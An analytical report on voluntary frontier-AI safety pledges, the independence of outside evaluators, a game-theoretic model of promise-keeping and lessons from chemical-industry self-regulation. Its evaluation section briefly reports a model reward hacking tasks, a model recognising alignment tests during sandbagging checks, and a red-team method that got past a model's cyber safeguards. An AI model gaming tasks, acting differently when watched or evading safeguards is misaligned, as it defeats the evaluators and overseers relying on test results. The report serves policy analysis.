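# Voluntary AI safety accords under competition, and the independence of outside evaluators

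## What companies promise, what evaluators do, and why competition strains the promise

A voluntary accord on AI safety is a public promise by several companies that no law obliges them to make or keep. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made such promises since 2023, including a promise to let outsiders test their models. The reason for outside testing is that a developer, although it knows its model best, earns money by releasing it. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

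A promise of outside testing is easy to keep until a test finds a serious problem. Suppose that two weeks before a planned release, an evaluator finds that the model will help a user break into computer networks if the user words the request in a certain way. A repair would take two months, and a rival will release its own model next week. The company can delay the release and lose customers, or release the model and hope that nobody hears of the finding. It can also take a middle course, such as calling the fault minor, asking the evaluator for milder wording, or allowing less time for the next test. Its choice depends heavily on how far it would fall behind its rivals by waiting and how likely outsiders are to learn of the finding. That likelihood depends largely on who the evaluator is and what the evaluator may see and publish.

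### Accords, frameworks and testing agreements

"Commitment" is a loose word in this field, and it covers promises of quite different kinds.

In a joint accord, several companies publicly make the same promise. One example is the White House Accord of September 2026, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary document on internal controls, audits and board oversight, signed by six companies. A joint promise is attractive because each signatory can hope its rivals will bear the same burden. The wording is usually general because every signatory has to agree to it.

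A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of danger. The company writes these rules itself and can change them without anyone else's agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects the frameworks' passages on outside testing. Anthropic provides for tests by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI undertakes to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". Under any of these terms, a company could skip an outside test and argue that it had kept to its rules.

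A testing agreement is a contract or understanding between one company and one evaluator that sets terms such as which model the evaluator gets, for how long, with what access, and who decides what is published. Governments make such agreements too. In May 2026 the US government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, under terms renegotiated from Biden-era agreements, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Among private evaluators, Apollo Research has published some of its terms with OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

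Such terms are still rarely published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers and evaluators mostly negotiate one-off confidential contracts, and that developers sometimes do not even name the evaluators they used. A company can therefore meet the literal terms of an accord by hiring an outside evaluator, even if the confidential contract gives that evaluator only four days to do the work.

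### What outside evaluators examine

An outside evaluator is a person or organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices but does not work for the developer. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some tests measure whether the model is able to hack or help someone make a biological weapon. Others measure its tendency to misbehave, for instance by lying or doing things nobody asked for. Evaluators also examine the safeguards, which are the filters and refusals meant to stop people from misusing the model's dangerous abilities.

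The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The ones that matter most here are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) it also examined the risks from agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.
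- Apollo Research tests for deception, and above all for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend) for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
- Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
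- SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Faculty, a British AI company, takes on model testing alongside other work for clients.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, often for their skill at cyberattack and for the strength of their safeguards.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, is its American counterpart.

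There is some evidence that this work changes what companies release. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in pre-release tests and that the developers then dealt with those problems.

How much a test reveals depends a lot on who runs it and how. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from the developer OpenAI, gives some of the best examples. METR's first results implied that the model GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were "reward hacking", in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A test can just as easily underestimate a model's ability. When UK AISI raised the amount of text that models could process during a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million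 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), performance improved by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result is a lower bound.

Someone testing safeguards has to attack as hard as a real attacker would. UK AISI's specialists found a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and built custom software to carry the method from one step to the next. A tester who had only typed in the requests one by one might have reported that the safeguards held.

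Misbehaviour is probably the hardest to test for, because a model may behave well only during the test. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores could lead to the removal of its abilities or block its release, then watched for deliberate underperformance. The model kept answering correctly. But in 52 per cent of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. The good behaviour is still evidence, but weaker evidence than the scores alone would suggest. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for such tendencies.

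Until recently, evaluators mostly worked on a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers can arise earlier, while the company uses a model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. These concerns have led to interest in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems.

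### Independence and competence

Independence here means an evaluator's freedom to choose its questions, reach its verdict and publish it without being penalized by the company it examines. Competence means having the skill, staff, time, tools and access to find problems and to test without causing harm. Anthropic asks for similar qualities in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, likewise gives independent methods and added expertise as reasons for using outside evaluators.

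Independence and access are each worth little without the other. A university researcher may owe the company nothing but be able to use only the public version of a model. Any fault she finds is worth knowing about, but if she finds none, a reader learns almost nothing, because there may be faults in a system she never saw. The company's own safety team can see everything, but even if its clean report is accurate, a reader can't distinguish it from one that a manager softened to meet a release date. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that company statements rest on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but lack the access to judge the risk.

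The awkward part is that a company hands out much of the competence. Access and time are its to give. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model is a case in point. The two sides agreed on five business days, and SecureBio disclosed to readers that it received four and had narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Such conditions can also bend the method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research according to which terms of access favour *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)

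's "faster, scalable, quantitative techniques" over slower studies of how people and systems interact.

Independence therefore depends on more than money. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Personal ties matter too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism that evaluators are too close to the companies they would police. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to the work. Both points seem right, because someone who knows how to test a frontier model has quite likely worked with people who build them.

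### Two firms and one promise: an invented example

The figures below are invented, and the units stand for whatever a firm cares about, such as profit or market position. Two firms have promised to submit their models to outside testing and to delay release if the testing finds a serious fault. Each can keep the promise or break it.

| | Rival keeps | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | 8 for each | 2 for the firm, 10 for the rival |
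| Firm breaks | 10 for the firm, 2 for the rival | 5 for each |

If breaking the promise carries no penalty, each firm does better by breaking it, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other firm keeps the promise, and 5 instead of 2 if the other breaks it. So both break it and get 5, although both would have preferred the 8 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In September 2026, a White House official told Curi that companies which find the situation so dire have every right and ability to throttle their own models. They do, but in this example a firm that throttles its models while the other does not gets 2, the lowest payoff.

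Now add a penalty. Let p be the chance that someone finds a breach and publishes it, and F what the firm then loses in customers, lawsuits or reputation. Breaking costs pF on average. Against a rival that keeps its promise, a firm compares 8 with 10 − pF, so keeping pays once pF exceeds 2. Against a rival that breaks, it compares 2 with 5 − pF, and keeping pays only once pF exceeds 3. Below 2, then, breaking always pays. Between 2 and 3 a firm keeps its promise only if it expects the other to, and above 3 keeping always pays. With F = 10:

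| p | pF | Rival keeps: break or keep | Rival breaks: break or keep | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 or 8 | 4 or 2 | Breaking always pays |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 or 8 | 2.5 or 2 | Keeping pays only if the rival keeps |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 or 8 | 1 or 2 | Keeping always pays |

The evaluator affects p, the chance that a breach becomes public. Someone has to find the breach, which takes competence, and then publish it, which takes independence, so we can treat p as the product of the two chances. An evaluator that finds 80 per cent of breaches but can publish only one finding in eight gives p = 0.1, as does one that can publish everything but finds only one breach in ten. An evaluator that finds 80 per cent and publishes half of them gives p = 0.4, which is enough to reverse the firm's decision in this example.

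An accord can help in the middle range, where the firms may settle into either keeping or breaking their promises, depending on what each expects of the other. A joint public promise gives each firm some reason to expect the other to keep its word. At p = 0.1 an accord cannot help, because a firm that fully trusted its rival would still gain by breaking its promise. A good evaluator also cannot make up for a public that cares little about broken promises. If F were 4 instead of 10, p = 0.4 would give a pF of only 1.6, and a firm would again gain by breaking its promise.

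Brundage and colleagues take a more hopeful view of competition than the one in the table. They expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an advantage with governments and large business customers. In the example, this advantage would raise the payoff of 2 for a firm that keeps its promise alone. If that payoff rose to 3, keeping the promise would be the better choice in every case once pF passed 2. But this depends on buyers being able to tell a real audit from a claim of one, and Brundage and colleagues also warn that without credible audits, less cautious firms can make similar safety claims at lower cost.

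Firms also meet more than once. Suppose each keeps its promise until it sees the other break, then breaks in every later round. A firm that breaks first gains 2 now (10 instead of 8) and loses 3 in every later round (5 instead of 8). If the discount factor d is the value today of one unit in the next round, the later losses are worth 3d/(1 − d), which equals or exceeds the gain of 2 when d is at least 0.4. The promise can then hold without a penalty, provided that every breach is detected. If the other firm detects a breach only with probability p, firms must value the future more for the promise to hold. The required discount factor rises to 2/(2 + 3p), which is about 0.63 for p = 0.4 and 0.87 for p = 0.1.

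The example leaves out several things that could change the result. With more than two firms, one firm that breaks its promise can unsettle all the others, and they cannot punish it by breaking their own promises without also hurting the firms that kept theirs. The promise is even harder to sustain if rivals can never win back a lead, because a firm that expects one early release to decide the contest has little reason to fear later losses. The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a breach. Under a rule to use outside evaluators "when available and feasible", a company can skip the test and deny that it broke the rule, and an evaluator that was never invited has no findings to publish.

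## The pledges of 2023 to 2025 and what became of them

Between 2023 and 2025 the leading AI companies made promises that varied greatly in how hard they would be to keep. Testing a model and publishing the results takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. Setting a danger threshold is easy at first but may restrict what the company can do later. Stopping work on a model can cause the company to fall behind its rivals. If competition leads companies to abandon promises, the easier ones should have lasted better than the harder ones. The record broadly fits that expectation, although the evidence is thin in places.

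### Test and disclose: the White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find faults (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. The remaining commitments covered marking AI-generated sound and images, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

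The companies said they would keep these pledges until laws on the same subjects came into force. The White House did not set up any way to check whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company got a point for each "yes" supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish.

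Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to invent a test for this. They checked whether a company named such a team and whether its documents described adequate resources or real authority for it, and only Google and Inflection passed.

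The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), ahead of Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it also had the least time.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6. The first group had slightly longer to publish its documents, but both had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If they are right, the promise itself may have changed rather little, because the high-scoring companies might have done much the same without signing, but the study can't settle this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and all other companies 40.7, but this is nearly the same comparison, because the July signers were the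 Forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7 per cent.

The scores for individual promises are more informative than the company averages. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but the researchers point out that the market rewards this anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had red-teamed their models in every area of risk the commitment listed, and that they had shared non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.

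Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with two of the three indicators each. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Some of the zeros matter less, since a few signatories largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. Companies also have an obvious reason to say little about their security, because a detailed account helps attackers. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

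High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92.2 per cent on the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no models for generating either got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 per cent. The researchers were also lenient when the evidence about a company's conduct was mixed. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

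All of these figures measure disclosure, which is only loosely connected to conduct. A company may guard its weights well and still score zero because it has published nothing about how it does so, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required it to publish anything. Scores can also be too high, since a company could earn a point by describing a practice that no outsider had inspected. An evaluator with access to the company could have caught both kinds of error. The study does show that, more than a year after most of the companies had signed, a diligent reader of their documents could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that future accords specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, for instance after six months.

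### Set thresholds: the Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more demanding than earlier pledges. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

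Read literally, this is already a promise to stop, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then and published a final version in August. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed the deadline. Z.ai still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The index also recommends that Mistral publish a full framework.

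Most of the large American developers met the deadline or came close to it, but it is less clear that their frameworks would stop a release. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such risks internally. In each case, the people under most pressure to release a model seem to have the final say on whether a threshold prevents it.

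### Stop: Anthropic's pledge before and after February 2026

Anthropic had made the best-known promise to pause training. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, required stronger sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs, as models became more capable. ASL-3, for instance, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards.

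The promise always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post written in their own names on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how that exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

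Anthropic also made smaller adjustments, which it lists in its history of the policy. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 for its models, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that did not include AI R&D-4.

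Each of these steps has a respectable explanation. Anthropic argued, for example, that a three-month limit made its teams test frequently rather than thoroughly. But the sequence also shows how easily a company that writes its own rule can change it when it nears the limit it set.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The protections already in place, including ASL-3, remain unconditional. Security strong enough to withstand states trying to steal model weights moves to the recommendations. An appendix lists the situations in which the company still promises to delay. The table compares these with the older rule.

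| Situation when safeguards are inadequate | Before (version 2) | After (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay, for as long as the lead lasts |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches its rivals |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, but Anthropic may invoke the exception | No promise to delay |
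| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Anthropic uses its best judgement |

The practical difference in the third row is smaller than the headlines suggested, because the old exception already covered a careless rival. Williams and Freund make this point and add that they had never thought a pause likely. The larger change is in the last row, where doubt about rivals mostly no longer counts in favour of stopping. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that a rival was careless before lowering its own safeguards. Under the new one, it has no duty to delay without strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information.

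The promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified the related threshold for automated research in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model would not cross it if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. When version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic intended this threshold to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. If that is still Anthropic's intent, the July change means the promises to delay would start to apply later.

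Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but Anthropic (2026) found the thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Second, governments, especially the US government, had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company may be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says its top security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

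Anthropic considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In exchange, Anthropic took on new duties. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the more dangerous of its internal ones. Each report will explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. An outside review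 is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request one.

Williams and Freund were hostile to the rewrite at first but ended up cautiously in favour. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report will not cause the scandal that breaking an explicit promise would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their frameworks without adopting the reports. They fault Anthropic for basing its argument so heavily on the absence of regulation while doing less to bring regulation about than that argument requires.

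In the end they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They argue that the old exception gave the company a reason to understate how much risk its models added, since a low estimate would let it proceed. The old thresholds created a similar temptation, because announcing that a model had reached one could trigger a very expensive upgrade or a pause.

This defence is fairly persuasive about honesty, but it doesn't make up for the loss of the pledge. A company that openly reserves the right to continue is more candid than one that promises to pause and would continue anyway, but it is no safer. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before competition had tested it, so nobody will know whether the company would have kept it.

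Some readers took the new text to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause at all. In version 3.1 (April 2026), the company stated that it remained free to pause, and in the July version it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the list. Because that wording expresses an attitude, an outsider could hardly show that the company had broken it.

### Does a lone pause reduce danger?

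In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully rise. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

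All three companies make roughly the same argument, which Anthropic has set out most fully. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stops, the others carry on and the careless ones set the pace, while the careful one loses the means to do safety research and influence policy. A lone pause would therefore leave the world no safer, and perhaps less safe.

The argument's premise is true, but the total danger from AI developers includes the danger from each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's systems have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's have an independent 10 per cent chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). If the careful company stops and the rival's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 10 per cent. The pause raises the overall risk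 only if it pushes the rival's own risk above 14.5 per cent.

Someone who wants to misuse a model for help with a weapon needs only one that will give it. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, a pause by the careful company may barely hinder them. The argument for clauses about rivals is therefore strongest where attackers can easily switch models. It is much weaker for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that sabotages the company's research or escapes its controls, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those less likely. Neither Anthropic's list of situations nor Google DeepMind's clause distinguishes between these two kinds of danger. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could do so in practice if the company applied it strictly.

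It is also uncertain whether the other companies would carry on if one paused. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal, since a company seldom gives up revenue to make a point. They think it might have led governments or rivals to act. Nobody has good evidence either way. The size of the effect plausibly depends on how much the pausing company reveals about its reasons.

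Any company can convince itself that it is the careful one and that careless rivals would take over if it paused. Whether that is true depends on which rival would take the lead. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. On these grades, a pause by Anthropic would mean a modest loss of caution if OpenAI took the lead and a considerable one if xAI did.

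How much a company loses by pausing depends on how long it pauses. A company that paused for a year might well lose the staff and money its safety research needs, but one that paused for a few weeks probably wouldn't. Both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training for weeks in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's argument is about falling behind, but the company doesn't estimate how long a pause would have to last before that happened.

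One developer's use of its clause may also lead others to use theirs. Suppose that one developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A second lowers its own safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third then cites the second to justify lowering its own. Each has kept to its framework, yet safeguards have weakened across the industry. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this decline but doesn't stop it. A fixed minimum would stop it, and Anthropic's unconditional commitment to ASL-3 is one, at least for the dangers that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost, which pushes safeguards to improve.

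A clause that depends on rivals' conduct can still be sensible. In the two-firm example, a firm that keeps its promise as long as the other does can sustain cooperation if each can see what the other is doing. The companies' clauses don't meet that condition, because no outside body regularly tells Anthropic whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate, or tells OpenAI about Anthropic's. Each has to guess about the other while competing with it.

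### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own as they approached their danger limits, and that some had cited their competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and judged that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators and graded each area. The institute averaged the grades and did not publish the individual ones. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

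These grades are informed opinion, but the panel was not a neutral sample of experts. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said of the companies that "they're planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's text, which allows for a release at a high level of risk but doesn't announce one. The finding that pledges were weakened is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a framework, and Anthropic's versions confirm it.

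The companies remain open to a pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them set the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that each can verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

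Mistral is the only one of the nine companies whose reply appears in the Axios report. It objected that the index penalises developers who publish their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe is itself a risk. The objection gives some reason to doubt Mistral's own grade, but it does not affect the finding about pauses, which concerns four other companies.

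## Two industries that policed themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

The American nuclear and chemical industries made similar promises after disasters. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and in 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in both industries feared that the public would blame all of them for one company's accident, and each industry set up a scheme to police itself. The chemical scheme seems to have done little about pollution, while the nuclear scheme has a good reputation, even with the industry's regulator. The main difference was what happened to companies that fell short.

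### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched its Responsible Care code in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and every member had to adopt it.

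Responsible Care placed very few measurable requirements on companies. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a scheme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the trade association. The association could expel members but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It held back partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

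Federal law makes plants report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could test the code against more than the companies' own publicity. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated a plant's expected emissions from its number of employees. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions. They combined these scores into one for each firm and tracked it from year to year.

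Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable non-members, and in the models that compared different firms they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead looked at whether firms changed after joining or leaving, they found no significant effect. They therefore advise caution about claiming that the code did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only non-members improved faster after 1990 than before.

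Their explanation is that a code without penalties gives cover to firms that do little. If outsiders can't tell a diligent member from an idle one, both get the same benefit from belonging. After an accident, either can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice. This could attract dirty firms and also let existing members relax. The evidence for the first effect is weaker. Dirty firms were overrepresented in 1990, but the association's existing members had to adopt the code whether they wanted cover or not, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms to join later.

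Two other economists, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, objected in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this method would make the code look worse than it was if firms joined because they found it hard to cut pollution and wanted to learn from others. They corrected for this using information about each firm's other plants. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey, for example, might make a company more willing to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. Even with this correction, they estimated in the version of the study published in 2013 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent.

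The record on accidents is better. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants by one statistical method and about 0.7 by another. A possible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. If so, AI companies should be more reliable about faults that annoy their customers than about faults that harm others, such as a model helping someone carry out an attack.

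### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association was overhauling the code. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's vice-president answered the critics by pointing to a new management system and third-party verification. Outside certification began in 2005. Accredited auditing firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

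The auditors, however, check how a company is managed, not what it emits. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that a company must show that it has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard doesn't set a level of pollution. In the final version of that study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

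Outside certification may still help, despite these results. The association modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and the 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut pollution more than others. The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent reduction in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, with nearly 1,200 plants under third-party audit. But that reduction is hard to credit to the code without knowing how non-members did over the same years.

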